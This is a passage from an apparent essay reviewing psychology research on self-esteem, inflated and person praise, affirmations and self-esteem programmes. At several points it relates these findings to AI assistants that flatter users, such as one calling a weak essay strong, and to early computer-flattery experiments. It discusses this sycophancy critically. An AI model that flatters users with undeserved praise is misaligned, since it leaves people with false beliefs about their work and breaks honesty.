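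A 1979 review by Mary Ann Scheirer and Robert Kraut found that school programmes that changed how pupils saw themselves generally did not raise their achievement. Programmes that did something else, such as involving parents in schoolwork, seemed to work better. Baumeister and colleagues suggest how raising self-esteem could backfire. If pupils work partly because good marks let them feel proud, a teacher who makes them feel proud whatever their marks removes a reason to work. They cite one experiment with struggling students that fits this explanation.

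### Findings on work, relationships and health

At work, people with higher self-esteem performed slightly better on average, but the results varied widely, and no study had followed workers long enough to show whether self-esteem or good performance came first. In laboratory tasks, self-esteem made little difference to how well people performed, but it did affect what they did after failing. In one experiment, people with high self-esteem tried longer than others after a single failure but gave up sooner after repeated failures when they had something else to try, which is probably the more sensible way to behave.

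Self-esteem also had little to do with popularity. When 542 ninth-graders named the classmates they liked most and least, popularity was unrelated to self-esteem, except that pupils with no mutual friendships had lower self-esteem. After researchers told people they had done badly on a test, those with high self-esteem were liked less by new acquaintances than those with low self-esteem, apparently because they became antagonistic.

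Most large studies found no link between self-esteem and smoking or heavy drinking, and teenagers with high self-esteem were, if anything, more willing to have sex early. Eating disorders were an exception. In one study of 400 schoolgirls, those with low self-esteem at 11 or 12 were more likely to have an eating disorder four years later. In another study, of about 800 children, low self-esteem at 11 predicted more antisocial behaviour at 13, as reported by parents and teachers, even after the researchers controlled for family relationships, friendships, IQ and social class. The review calls this the best available study of self-esteem and antisocial behaviour, which fits poorly with its overall verdict that self-esteem is "not a major predictor or cause of almost anything".

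### Feeling good and taking the initiative

Baumeister and colleagues did find two benefits of high self-esteem. The first is that people who have it feel better. In a survey of more than 13,000 students in 31 countries, self-esteem correlated .47 with life satisfaction, more strongly than anything else the researchers measured. Baumeister and colleagues say they are persuaded that self-esteem makes people happier, although they admit that no study had shown this. The evidence is a correlation between two self-reports, which they had refused to accept for looks or popularity. They accept it here because, they say, nobody has an objective measure of happiness.

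The second benefit is initiative. People with high self-esteem are more willing to start a conversation with a stranger, criticise a plan that their group supports, or leave an unhappy relationship. In a six-month study of nearly 600 employees, those with high self-esteem spoke up more, according to their colleagues, but self-esteem explained only 1 per cent of the differences in how much people spoke up.

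Confidence can lead people to take the initiative for bad aims as well as good ones. Christina Salmivalli and colleagues asked more than 300 Finnish teenagers to describe how their classmates behaved when somebody was being bullied. Teenagers with defensive high self-esteem, who thought well of themselves and took criticism badly, were more likely to bully or to help a bully. Those with high self-esteem who weren't defensive were more likely to stand up for the victim. Self-esteem alone didn't predict who the bullies were. When Israeli 12-year-olds were given puzzles that were secretly impossible, the children who cheated most and those who cheated least both had high self-esteem, but the ones who cheated most also had a strong need for approval.

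These studies can't show that confidence came first, since a boy may become more confident by bullying others. If it does come first, the confident person enjoys feeling good, but his classmates, partners or colleagues suffer when he acts badly. A user who tells an assistant about a plan to confront her sister may leave the conversation happier and more ready to act, and whether that is good depends largely on the plan.

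The authors therefore advise against praising children just for being themselves, which they think is more likely to encourage narcissism than to help. They would praise good work and behaviour, criticise bad work and behaviour, and let self-esteem rise as people improve. They describe these closing views as informed opinion, not proven fact.

### The dispute with Orth and Robins

In an earlier dispute over the review, William Swann and colleagues objected in 2007 that it tested whether people's overall opinion of themselves predicted specific outcomes, which general attitudes predict poorly. Someone's sense of worth, for example, is a poor guide to how they will do in a trigonometry test. Krueger, Vohs and Baumeister (2008), in *Is the Allure of Self-Esteem a Mirage After All?*, replied that they had made the same point in 2003, and that they had tested overall self-esteem because the society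 had asked them to evaluate it. They agreed that narrower beliefs, such as confidence in doing a particular task, predict behaviour better, but argued that overall self-esteem gives people no particular reason to act. Swann and colleagues answered that Baumeister himself had found that people with high self-esteem persist longer after failure.

The dispute resumed when Orth and Robins argued in 2022 that self-esteem is beneficial after all. Krueger, Baumeister and Vohs (2022), in *Feeling good without doing good*, objected that its effects on objective outcomes depend on the outcome and the area of life. In their view the appeal of high self-esteem is still "largely a matter of mind and memory, not behavior". Orth and Robins (2022), in *The Benefits of Self-Esteem*, replied with a list of objective measures on which studies had found benefits:

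| Area of life | Objective measures |
|---|---|
| School | Test scores, dropping out, getting a degree |
| Work | Being employed |
| Relationships | Observed behaviour |
| Mental health | Prescriptions for antidepressants |
| Physical health | Fitness of the heart and lungs |
| Antisocial behaviour | Criminal convictions |

This list shows that the benefits aren't confined to how people describe their lives, but it doesn't show that self-esteem caused them. Outside school, the pooled estimates still rest mostly on self-reports. Orth and Robins accept that effects are often weaker on objective measures, but attribute this partly to flaws in those measures. Criminal records, for instance, miss most offences because the police never detect them. A poor measure does make a real effect look smaller, but generous self-ratings could also make the subjective effects look bigger.

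Orth and Robins agree that generous self-ratings could inflate simple correlations, but reply that controlling for earlier ratings removes much of the exaggeration.

The remaining distortion can still be as large as the effects in dispute. A constant tendency to give generous ratings distorts the calculation just as the stable home did in the earlier example, where the formula gave .10 although self-esteem had no influence. Harris and Orth's estimate for relationships was smaller, at .08. Generous ratings can't explain the results for test scores, because pupils don't mark their own tests, but a stable home could.

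Orth and Robins also point out that they used a method the 2003 review had recommended. In that review, Baumeister and colleagues wrote that if self-esteem predicts later performance after controlling for earlier performance, researchers may tentatively infer that self-esteem is a cause. They called this test "highly conservative" because, if self-esteem had already raised a pupil's earlier marks, controlling for those marks would hide part of its effect. So it is awkward for them to reject results from a test they recommended. But they were wrong to think the test could only underestimate the effect, since a stable cause of both self-esteem and performance can make self-esteem appear to have an effect when it has none.

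Krueger, Baumeister and Vohs accept that self-esteem is associated with happiness and persistence, and in their 2022 objection they allow that high self-esteem may improve some objective outcomes. Orth and Robins accept that self-reports can be exaggerated, and they criticise earlier enthusiasts for treating self-esteem as a cure for everything. The two sides still disagree about how much of the small effect on marks, jobs and health is causal, and how much of the larger effect on satisfaction only reflects a tendency to answer questions favourably.

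Orth and Robins are closer to the 2003 review on whether raising self-esteem improves people's lives. The review found no evidence that it does. Orth and Robins cite meta-analyses in which programmes did raise self-esteem, but they agree that researchers still need randomised trials. Many school programmes also teach study skills or ways to settle conflicts, so the trials would have to raise self-esteem without teaching these. Otherwise nobody could tell which part had helped.

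## The case that it depends on who is affirmed and for what

Even if Orth and Robins are right that self-esteem improves people's lives, adults may do harm when they try to raise it. Eddie Brummelman, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, made this argument in *How to raise children's self-esteem?* (2022), a comment on their review. He accepted that self-esteem has modest benefits at every age, but noted that Orth and Robins had not aimed to suggest ways to raise it in children. Without guidance, he wrote, well-meaning adults may turn to inflated praise, which could lower children's self-esteem or make them narcissistic. In their reply, Orth and Robins called his framework compelling.

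If Brummelman is right, there is no general answer to whether affirmation helps, because the same sentence may encourage one child and discourage another.

### Realistic feedback, growth and steady regard

*Raising Children With High Self-Esteem (But Not Narcissism)* (Brummelman and Sedikides, 2020) proposes that self-esteem and narcissism develop from different beliefs. Children with high self-esteem have a favourable but fairly accurate opinion of themselves, want to improve, and still feel worthwhile when they fail. Narcissistic children overrate themselves, want to be better than others, and swing between arrogance and shame.

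Brummelman and Sedikides recommend three things to parents. Suppose a girl plays a piano piece with several mistakes. Her father can give realistic feedback by telling her that the slow part went well and the fast part isn't steady yet. He can focus on growth by comparing her playing with last month's rather than with her classmates'. And he can show what they call unconditional regard by being as warm with her as if she had played perfectly. He can make it clear that he accepts her without praising everything she does, and he can still correct her behaviour.

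The evidence for realistic feedback is correlational. Lee and colleagues (2017) found that children had better marks and fewer symptoms of depression when their parents' praise was accurate than when it was too high or too low. Children who felt the praise was slightly overstated did just as well. But a depressed child may be more likely to think her parents misjudge her, so low mood could explain the link.

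In an experiment on growth by Gürel and colleagues (2020), children reflected on how they had improved over time. This made them prouder of themselves without making them want to be superior to others. Brummelman and Sedikides describe this as a rise in self-esteem, but pride straight after an exercise is at most state self-esteem.

### What inflated praise does

In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!* (2014), Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues ran the first experiments on inflated praise. They asked 712 adults, most of them parents, to read about six imaginary children and write down how they would praise each one. The adults inflated 33 per cent of their praise for children with low self-esteem and 18 per cent for children with high self-esteem (d = 0.46). The researchers then filmed 114 parents at home as they gave their own child 12 maths exercises. Children with lower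 self-esteem again received more inflated praise (correlation −.23), even after the researchers controlled for how many answers the child got right.

To see what the praise does, the researchers asked 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a Dutch science museum to copy Van Gogh's *Wild Roses*. Each child then received a note supposedly written by a professional painter. At random, the note called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful", or left out any judgment. The children then chose four more pictures to copy, picking an easy or a hard one each time. The researchers told them that they would make more mistakes on the hard ones but also learn more.

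On average, praise made no difference to these choices, but its effect depended on the child's self-esteem. For each standard deviation lower in self-esteem, children chose about 0.26 fewer hard pictures after inflated praise and about 0.29 more after plain praise. Compared with plain praise, inflated praise led children whose self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below average to choose significantly fewer hard pictures, and it led those more than 0.5 above average to choose more.

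Brummelman and colleagues think "incredibly" sets a standard for next time. In their account, a child who doubts herself fears she can't be incredible twice, while a confident child wants to show that she can. This is a guess, because they didn't measure the fear. The evidence of harm also rests on few children. If self-esteem follows a bell curve, only about one child in ten scores that low, or roughly eight in each group of 80. The estimate for those eight depends heavily on a straight line the researchers fitted to all the children's choices.

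A later experiment by Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022), *Parental praise and children's exploration*, did not find the harm again. Children copied a line 60 times in virtual reality without seeing what they drew, and a green or red signal after each attempt showed whether they had succeeded. Halfway through, a parent said "You did well!", "You did incredibly well!" or nothing about their performance. The researchers measured how much the children changed their movements after a failure, because a child who repeats a failed movement won't find a better one.

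Among the 192 children in the analysis, inflated praise had no significant effect, even on those with low self-esteem. Plain praise, however, made children with low self-esteem try more variations and children with high self-esteem try fewer. The drawing experiment showed the same pattern for plain praise, so this result has held up twice, though Brummelman and colleagues had not expected it in the second experiment. They suggest that a confident child who hears "You did well!" may wonder why her mother thinks less of her than she thinks of herself. The result complicates the obvious advice to praise everyone modestly, because a parent or an AI assistant that did so might hold back the most confident.

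The researchers counted praise as inflated if it contained a strong adverb or adjective, whether or not the child deserved it. In the homes they filmed, children got 11 of the 12 exercises right on average, so a parent who said "Very good!" was often correct. These studies are therefore mostly about emphatic wording. They offer little evidence about an assistant that calls a weak essay strong, which also leaves the user with a false belief about the essay.

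#### What children read into praise

Children may also infer from praise what an adult thinks of their ability. In *You did incredibly well!* (2023), when a teacher gave one pupil inflated praise and another modest praise, 79 per cent of the children judged the first pupil to be less smart, and 83 per cent thought that pupil had worked harder. They seem to have reasoned that a teacher gives inflated praise when a weaker pupil does well.

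Praise from a teacher apparently doesn't make children feel less smart. *Does teacher praise make children feel less smart?* (2026) reports two experiments in a virtual classroom, with 212 and 225 children aged 7 to 13. Each child performed as well as a virtual classmate, and the teacher then praised the child, the classmate, both or neither. The researchers had predicted that praised children would feel less smart, but they found no evidence of this in the children's answers, heart rate or blushing. The second experiment suggested that children took the praise as a sign that the teacher liked them. These results favour praise, and they are some of the more trustworthy evidence on it because the researchers registered their predictions in advance and then reported that the predictions had failed.

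### Overvaluation, warmth and narcissism

A single compliment probably won't make anyone narcissistic. Brummelman is concerned with parental overvaluation, in which parents see their child as more special and entitled than other children. These parents tend to think their child is cleverer than average when an IQ test shows otherwise. Some told researchers that their child knew *The Tale of Benson Bunny*, a book that does not exist.

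*Origins of narcissism in children* (2015) followed 565 Dutch children and their parents through four surveys, six months apart. Children whose parents overvalued them later became more narcissistic, but their self-esteem did not rise. Children whose parents were warm and affectionate later had higher self-esteem, but were no more or less narcissistic. These separate effects are the most persuasive part of the study, because if some families just described everything favourably, overvaluation, warmth, narcissism and self-esteem should all have risen together.

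But the study used the traditional longitudinal method that Lucas criticised, so a stable difference between families could have produced the result. Inherited narcissism is an obvious candidate, because the trait is partly heritable and narcissistic parents are more likely to overvalue their children. *The Apple of Daddy's Eye* found that overvaluation links the narcissistic traits of fathers and children. This could mean that fathers pass on narcissism by overvaluing their children, or that children inherit the trait from fathers who also happen to overvalue them.

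Later studies support the link between overvaluation and narcissism better than the link between warmth and self-esteem. *Praise Addiction in Children* (Brummelman, Grapsas and Wiers, 2025) studied 221 children and found that overvaluation correlated .27 with narcissism and −.03 with self-esteem, consistent with the earlier study. Warmth correlated only .11 with self-esteem, which was not significant, although a sample of that size could easily miss a small effect. The data are cross-sectional and come from one museum in the winter of 2014 to 2015. *Narcissistic traits in young people* found a strong association between narcissism and remembered overvaluation, but memory is a poor guide here because people who think they are superior may well remember their parents thinking so too.

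Independent long-term evidence is scarce. *Are Parenting Practices Associated with the Development of Narcissism?* (Wetzel and Robins, 2016) followed 674 Mexican-origin families over several years, but it examined warmth, hostility and monitoring, not overvaluation. Brummelman and Sedikides cite this study as further evidence that a lack of warmth does not cause narcissism.

Inflated praise may be one way parents pass on an exaggerated opinion of their children. For *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017), Brummelman and colleagues coded parents' praise from observed conversations with their children. Inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem. It also predicted more narcissism 6, 12 and 18 months later, but only in children who already had high self-esteem. The 2014 paper suggested that adults might save inflated praise for confident children because it encourages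 them to take on challenges, but the same praise may make those children more narcissistic over time.

### Self-esteem that depends on success

The social psychologist Jennifer Crocker offers a reason why raising self-esteem can have downsides even when it works. In *Contingencies of Self-Worth* (2001), she and Connie Wolfe argued that people differ in what they have to be or do to feel worthwhile. One person needs good marks, another needs to look attractive, and another needs other people's approval. Good or bad news in that area affects their self-esteem much more than news in other areas. Two students can have equally high self-esteem on average, but one can lose most of it whenever an exam goes badly.

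Crocker and Lora Park described the harms of pursuing self-esteem in *The Costly Pursuit of Self-Esteem* (2004). A student who has to prove that he is clever will treat a mistake as a threat. He may make excuses for it, avoid hard courses, or spend a conversation with a friend worrying about how he comes across. Success feels good, but the feeling soon fades and he needs another success. These harms come from the pursuit, so someone who has self-esteem without needing to earn it would avoid most of them.

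Crocker therefore disagrees with Baumeister and colleagues, who want pride to be a reward for good work. In Crocker's view, a child who learns that lesson too thoroughly will feel worthless when her work is bad. Brummelman and Sedikides try to keep both ideas by recommending that feedback depend on the quality of the work but that the child be accepted regardless.

An experiment on person praise fits Crocker's account. In *On Feeding Those Hungry for Praise*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) had 313 children play a computer game against an invented opponent. After a practice round, an adult supposedly watching online wrote "Wow, you're great!", wrote "Wow, you did a great job!" or did not comment on how they had played. The computer then made half of the children lose. After losing, children told they were great felt more ashamed than those told they did a great job (d = 0.49), and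 the effect was strongest in children with low self-esteem. After a win, shame fell in all three groups. The children may have concluded that the adult valued them only for winning, but the researchers did not ask them. The shame was mild, rising from 0.51 to 0.77 on a scale that goes up to 4.

In a separate survey for the same paper, parents gave person praise to imaginary children with low self-esteem more than twice as often as to those with high self-esteem (30 per cent versus 14 per cent). Adults seem to choose this kind of praise because it directly contradicts the child's doubts.

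Studies of parents point the same way. In a June 2026 update to BOLD's *The delicate art of raising children’s self-esteem*, Brummelman cites a 2023 meta-analysis in which children whose parents accepted them only conditionally had more contingent self-esteem and more symptoms of depression. Brummelman and Sedikides also describe a randomised trial in which researchers asked some children to recall times when other people had accepted and valued them unconditionally. Three weeks later, the children got their first report card of the year. Low grades made children ashamed, but much less so if they had done the exercise. However, the children were remembering acceptance from people who knew them, not being affirmed during the trial. An assistant cannot supply that kind of acceptance by writing "I accept you".

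Crocker's theory predicts that students who stake their worth on marks will lose more self-esteem after a failed exam than students who stake it on their looks, even if both groups cared equally about passing. If the two groups lost the same amount, the theory would be wrong. A separate experiment could test whether praise can create such a stake by giving some students weeks of praise for their intelligence and others equally warm replies about something else, then comparing how the two groups feel after a bad mark.

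Some children seem to rely unusually heavily on praise. In the praise addiction study, children could press a key to hear a compliment, but the number of presses required doubled each time, from two for the second compliment to 2,048 for the twelfth. Children whose parents described them as dependent on praise pressed more (correlation .19). They also tended to have slightly lower self-esteem, though that link was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Brummelman and colleagues had praised some children, chosen at random, ten times beforehand, and this did not significantly change how long they kept pressing. So children differ in how much they seek praise, but there is no evidence yet that a short burst of it makes them dependent.

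### Praise that contradicts a person's opinion of themselves

William Swann, who had criticised the 2003 review, doubts that people with low self-esteem readily accept praise. According to his self-verification theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when they think poorly of themselves. A stable self-image helps them predict how others will treat them, and a stranger who admires them too much will eventually be disappointed. In *Why People Self-Verify* (1992), Swann and colleagues let people choose between a stranger who had evaluated them favourably and one who had evaluated them unfavourably. People with a negative view of themselves tended to choose the critic.

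Under Swann's theory, such people may enjoy praise and still not believe it. Brummelman's article for BOLD mentions a boy whose mother had lavished praise on his drawings but who told his teacher, "I know others are better than me." The theory also gives reason to expect trouble when people with low self-esteem repeat positive statements about themselves, or when friends try to talk them out of feeling bad.

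This explanation failed when the drawing experiment tested it. Children with low self-esteem found the note calling their drawing "incredibly beautiful" as sincere as the plainer note, and as sincere as other children found it. In defense of Swann's theory, Brummelman and colleagues reply that a compliment about a drawing doesn't contradict a child's low opinion of herself as a person. That is reasonable, but the theory would be impossible to refute if its supporters could say this after every failed test, so they need to specify beforehand which opinion the praise contradicts.

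Self-verification is the idea that people prefer feedback that matches how they see themselves. To test whether it explains how people react to praise for their writing, a study could recruit people who believe they write badly and give each of them one glowing and one critical assessment of a story they wrote. After they have had time to think, they should rate the critical assessment as more accurate and ask the same critic to read their next story. If most of them instead believe the admirer and go back to him, self-verification does not explain their reactions.

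If Swann is right, many insecure users will discount an assistant's flattery, so it will do them little good and perhaps little harm. Crocker's account gives more reason to worry about users who believe the flattery, because they then have something to live up to.

### Experiments, correlations and children

The claims behind this position have very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Evidence | Who took part |
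|---|---|---|
| Adults inflate their praise more for children with low self-esteem | Experiment and home observation | Adults, mostly parents |
| Inflated praise makes children with low self-esteem avoid challenges | One experiment; a second, with a different outcome, found no effect | Children |
| Plain praise encourages children with low self-esteem | Two experiments | Children |
| Person praise makes failure more shameful | Experiment | Children |
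| Overvaluation increases narcissism | Correlations, some over time | Mostly children |
| Warmth increases self-esteem | Correlation over time, not significant in a later one-off survey | Children |
| Accurate praise improves marks and mood | Correlation | Children |
| People who think badly of themselves prefer a critic | Choices in the laboratory | Adults |

Nearly all the experiments on inflated and person praise come from Brummelman and his collaborators, who tested Dutch children, often visitors to the same museum. They gave each child one sentence of praise and measured the effect within minutes. Parents repeat their praise for years, which might strengthen the effect or teach children to ignore it.

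Adults may react differently. Brummelman and colleagues chose children in late childhood because children that age take other people's judgments especially seriously, and they expect inflated praise to matter less as people move through adulthood. If so, an assistant's flattery would be less likely to discourage an adult with low self-esteem, but plain encouragement would probably help less too. Adults also choose whose opinion to ask for, which the children could not do.

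When Brummelman and Sedikides wrote in 2020, no study had tested the practical advice as a whole. That would mean teaching parents to give realistic feedback, focus on growth and show unconditional regard, and then checking whether their children gained self-esteem without becoming more narcissistic. Such a trial would have to measure the children's self-esteem before it began. In the drawing experiment, praise encouraged some children and discouraged others, so its average effect was close to zero. A company that tests a more complimentary assistant on all its users at once could miss similar differences if it looks only at the average.

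## Can words raise self-esteem?

The children in Brummelman's experiments each heard one sentence of praise. Programmes to raise adults' self-esteem usually involve far more, such as several weeks of therapy, a support group, or a course on how people come to think badly of themselves. *Self-esteem Interventions in Adults* (Niveau, New and Beaudoin, 2021) pooled 119 studies of such programmes, with 8,394 participants. On average, self-esteem rose by 0.38 standard deviations, which is about 2 points on the 30-point Rosenberg scale if its standard deviation is 5 points.

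### Programmes for adults

The true average is probably lower. Journals are more likely to publish a small study that finds a large effect than one that finds nothing. Niveau and colleagues estimated that about 20 weaker results were missing, and the average fell to 0.29 after they adjusted for these.

The effect also depends on what the control group was doing. It was 0.47 against a waiting list or usual treatment, 0.26 against some other activity, and 0.20 against a placebo, meaning an activity that participants could mistake for the real treatment. Some of the apparent benefit therefore seems to come from meeting a researcher and expecting to feel better. However, the placebo studies more often tested healthy people, so the type of control group may not explain the whole difference. Another 45 studies had no control group, so people who joined at a low point and recovered on their own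 count as successes.

| Type of programme | Effect on self-esteem (d) | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness or relaxation | 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.95 | 3 |
| Art therapy | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.83 | 7 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.62 | 24 |
| Support groups | 0.43 | 0.07 to 0.79 | 3 |
| Education about psychology, or counselling | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.58 | 8 |
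| Gratitude, compassion and similar exercises | 0.29 | 0.07 to 0.50 | 6 |
| Pairing the self with positive words or images | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 | 14 |
| Recalling and rethinking one's past | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 13 |
| Physical activity | 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.46 | 4 |
| Positive statements about oneself | 0.19 (not significant) | −0.06 to 0.45 | 4 |

The ranking is uncertain because most types have few results. For example, correcting for missing studies cuts the figure for mindfulness from 0.62 to 0.39.

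None of these types consists of compliments from another person. The closest is probably the pairing technique, in which a computer repeatedly shows the word "I" or the person's name beside pleasant words or images. Studies of it mostly used indirect tests, such as how quickly people link themselves with good words, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would rate themselves more highly if asked. An earlier and larger meta-analysis found no effect.

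Online programmes did worse than face-to-face ones (0.24 against 0.40), although only 12 results came from online studies. In one of the better online trials, 472 healthy adults did either compassion exercises or a placebo task. The exercises raised self-esteem by only 0.02 more than the placebo. An AI assistant can respond to what a user writes, which a fixed exercise can't, but a company shouldn't assume that its app will match a face-to-face therapist.

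Most of the studies measured trait self-esteem, so a passing good mood is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Niveau and colleagues found no sign that the gains shrank after programmes ended, and some studies followed people for a year. But many studies did not follow up, so a gradual decline could have gone unnoticed.

### Why therapy may work without praise

Cognitive behavioural therapy has the most evidence for raising self-esteem. One version follows the psychologist Melanie Fennell, who described low self-esteem as a vicious circle. Suppose a man concludes that he is boring because his classmates mocked him. He expects people to reject him if he talks, so he stays quiet at parties. Nobody talks to him for long, and he takes this as proof that he is boring. A therapist explains the circle and helps him question his reading of events and test it, perhaps by inviting two colleagues to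 lunch. The therapist doesn't need to tell him that he is interesting.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of CBT interventions* (Kolubinski et al., 2018) pooled seven studies of Fennell's approach. Self-esteem rose by 1.12 standard deviations after weekly sessions and by 0.34 after one-day workshops. The first figure is very large, but it comes from a few studies that relied on participants' own reports. The difference between the two formats suggests that people need time to practise, though Niveau and colleagues, who looked at all types of programme, found no link between length and effect.

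Therapy for depression also raises self-esteem. *Effect of psychotherapy for adult depression on self-esteem* (Bhattacharya, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) combined 19 randomised trials with 3,423 participants. The average gain was 0.63, but the results varied greatly, and only six trials had a low risk of bias. Treatments that relieved depression more also tended to raise self-esteem more. The gain in self-esteem may simply be a result of recovery, with people judging themselves less harshly once their depression lifts.

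This is good evidence that conversation can raise self-esteem. But the conversations were structured, often involved homework, and took place with people who had sought or accepted treatment. They support an assistant helping a user question the thought "everyone finds me boring" more than they support it replying "you're a fascinating person".

### Praise and feedback for children

The best evidence for praise comes from schools. O'Mara, Marsh and Craven (2005), in *Self-concept intervention research in school settings*, found that praise or feedback improved pupils' opinions of themselves more than discussion groups or counselling did. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 145 studies of children, the same researchers and Debus found an average effect of 0.51. Programmes that used praise or feedback again had the largest effects, and the gains held up in follow-ups from three weeks to 14 months later.

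However, the category "praise or feedback" covers different things. A teacher who writes "your fractions are right now, but check the minus signs" praises the pupil and helps her improve. If the pupil then thinks better of herself, the reason could be the praise, the help, or the better marks that follow. The category also doesn't distinguish deserved praise from undeserved praise.

The 2006 analysis also found that it is easier to change what children think of themselves in one area than what they think of themselves overall. When programmes targeted one area, such as mathematics, and researchers measured self-esteem in that area, the average effect was 1.16, more than twice the overall figure. But the prospective effects that Orth and Robins cite are for global self-esteem, so we can't assume they also follow from a large gain in a pupil's opinion of her mathematics.

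An older meta-analysis of 116 studies of children and adolescents, by Haney and Durlak (1998), found that programmes aimed directly at self-esteem raised it by 0.57, while programmes aimed at something else, such as behaviour or social skills, raised it by only 0.10. This result is awkward for Baumeister and colleagues, because if self-esteem mostly follows from doing well, teaching children useful skills should have raised it more. Perhaps the programmes with other aims didn't improve the children's skills enough. Children in the self-esteem programmes may also have learned which answers the adults hoped to see.

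Haney and Durlak also found that programmes for children who already had problems worked much better than preventive programmes for children in general (effects of 0.47 and 0.09). The pattern is weaker in adults (0.45 in people with psychiatric conditions and 0.28 in healthy people), and differences in how the studies were run could explain the adult difference. An assistant that praises everyone is mostly praising people who resemble the preventive groups.

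A recent experiment in Hungary tested something much closer to a bare compliment. Keller (2026), in *The effect of positive feedback on primary school students’ academic self-concept*, studied 1,253 pupils in grades 5 to 8 at 19 rural schools. The pupils rated their own ability in mathematics and then took a test. The computer showed a randomly chosen half of them a positive message about their performance, regardless of how they had done. All the pupils then rated their ability again.

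Pupils who saw the message rated their mathematics 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others did. The effect was 0.18 for girls and 0.12 for boys, but neither the difference between them nor the effect for boys alone was significant. Because Keller assigned the message at random, better work can't explain the higher ratings. One automated sentence changed what children thought of their mathematics, at least for a few minutes. They may simply have treated it as information about a test whose results they didn't know, which doesn't mean they felt more worthwhile as people.

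### Repeating "I'm a lovable person"

Many self-help books advise people to praise themselves. *Positive self-statements* (Wood, Perunovic and Lee, 2009) tested this advice in two experiments. In one, participants either repeated "I'm a lovable person" or didn't. In the other, they thought either about how the sentence was true of them or about how it was both true and untrue. Among people with low self-esteem, those who repeated the sentence or thought only about how it was true felt worse than the others. People with high self-esteem who did the same felt slightly better.

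A common explanation is that the sentence clashes with what people with low self-esteem believe about themselves. A woman who thinks nobody could love her may respond to it by remembering people who left her. In National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking*, Wood suggests that specific, hard-to-dispute statements may work better, such as "I choose good gifts for people" instead of "I'm a generous person".

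Other researchers looked for this harm and did not find it. Flynn and Bordieri (2020), in *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, randomly assigned about 225 people to use a positive statement or no statement. The two groups did not differ in mood or state self-esteem afterwards, whether people had high or low trait self-esteem. In a second study, of about 237 people, positive statements did no better or worse than writing about one's values, either immediately or three days later. Everyone did one of the two exercises, so the study can't show whether either was better than doing nothing.

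The first study is therefore the stronger evidence against Wood's result. If its groups were equal in size, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. Wood's claim concerns only people with low self-esteem, who were a fraction of the sample, so the study could have missed a smaller harm. But it found no benefit either, and Niveau and colleagues found no significant average benefit across four results. Both the popular warning that affirmations backfire and the advice to use them now look doubtful.

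Even if the harm were real, it would be a poor guide to how people react to an assistant's praise, because people in these experiments had to say the sentence to themselves, and people with low self-esteem seem unusually sceptical of themselves.

### Whose praise people believe

*Self-Esteem Maintenance Processes* (Josephs, Bosson and Jacobs, 2003) tested that scepticism in four studies of students with especially high or low self-esteem. In the first, 144 students solved 15 anagrams. The experimenter told them that anagrams predicted scores on an important university entrance test, and that improvement was the best sign of ability. Some students got anagrams that became easier, so they could notice themselves getting faster, while the rest got them in random order. The experimenter then glanced at the results and either said "you did really well on a couple near the end" or made a neutral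 remark. Afterwards, the students rated how much they had improved, from 1 to 9.

| Students' self-esteem | Random order, neutral remark | Easier anagrams, neutral remark | Random order, praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.3 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| High | 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

Students with low self-esteem gave themselves almost no credit for getting faster, but they believed the experimenter as readily as the confident students did. They did believe their own negative feedback. In the third study, when the anagrams became harder, they concluded that they had got worse, even if the experimenter said nothing critical. In the fourth study, they said they would believe reassurance from others more than their own.

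Only the second study measured self-esteem as an outcome. Among students with low trait self-esteem, state self-esteem averaged 54.1 after the experimenter praised them and 49.4 when their only positive feedback was their own improvement, on a scale from 16 to 80. The gap was smaller among confident students (67.6 against 65.4), but the study found no significant evidence that the source of the feedback mattered more to one group than to the other. It also had no group that received neither kind of feedback, so it can't show how far praise raised anyone's self-esteem above its usual level.

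In that study, the students whom the experimenter praised had taken longer over the last three anagrams than over the first three. Josephs and colleagues consider the slowdown too small to matter, but these students hadn't become faster, and they still reported that they had improved. This matters for sycophancy because people may readily accept false praise from someone who seems to know.

This fits poorly with Swann's view that people with low self-esteem resist praise. Josephs and colleagues partly reconcile the two by pointing out that the students had no settled opinion of their skill at anagrams that praise could contradict. They also note that in everyday life people often say something kind in a tone, or with a look, that suggests the opposite. An assistant's written praise comes without a tone of voice or a look, so it might be easier to believe. But a user who prefers criticism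 can tell the assistant to be harsh.

### Does praise from a machine count?

Josephs and colleagues offer three possible reasons why people with low self-esteem believe an outsider more than themselves. They may fear seeming boastful if they claim success on their own authority. They may not consider themselves competent judges. Or they may care mainly about whether other people accept them, which they can't judge from their own sense of success. The experiments can't separate these reasons, which lead to different expectations about AI.

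If people mainly want a competent judge, an assistant's praise could be effective. Many users trust an assistant to explain tax law or find errors in their code, so they may also trust it when it calls their short story excellent.

If people mainly want acceptance, the assistant's praise should do much less. Sociometer theory, which the psychologist Mark Leary developed in the 1990s, predicts this. In this theory, self-esteem works like a fuel gauge for belonging. People needed groups to survive, so they became sensitive to signs that others might exclude them, and low self-esteem is how a perceived risk of exclusion feels. On this view, praise that brings no real acceptance shouldn't raise self-esteem for long, and an assistant can't include users in a social group or exclude them from one.

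Some of the evidence fits this theory. In de Moor and colleagues' data, relationships affected self-esteem more than self-esteem affected relationships. Niveau and colleagues found that group programmes worked better than individual ones (0.44 against 0.31), as expected if belonging matters, but the advantage disappeared when they accounted for the type of control group. The theory doesn't easily explain why Keller's pupils had a higher opinion of their mathematics after a message from a computer, which could neither accept nor reject them. Its defenders could reply that a pupil's opinion of her mathematics isn't the same as her sense of worth.

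Experiments on flattery from computers go back to *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), by Fogg and Nass. People who had worked on a task with a computer felt better and rated their own performance more highly after it praised them, even though they knew the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done. But they met the computer only once, so they didn't have time to get used to its flattery.

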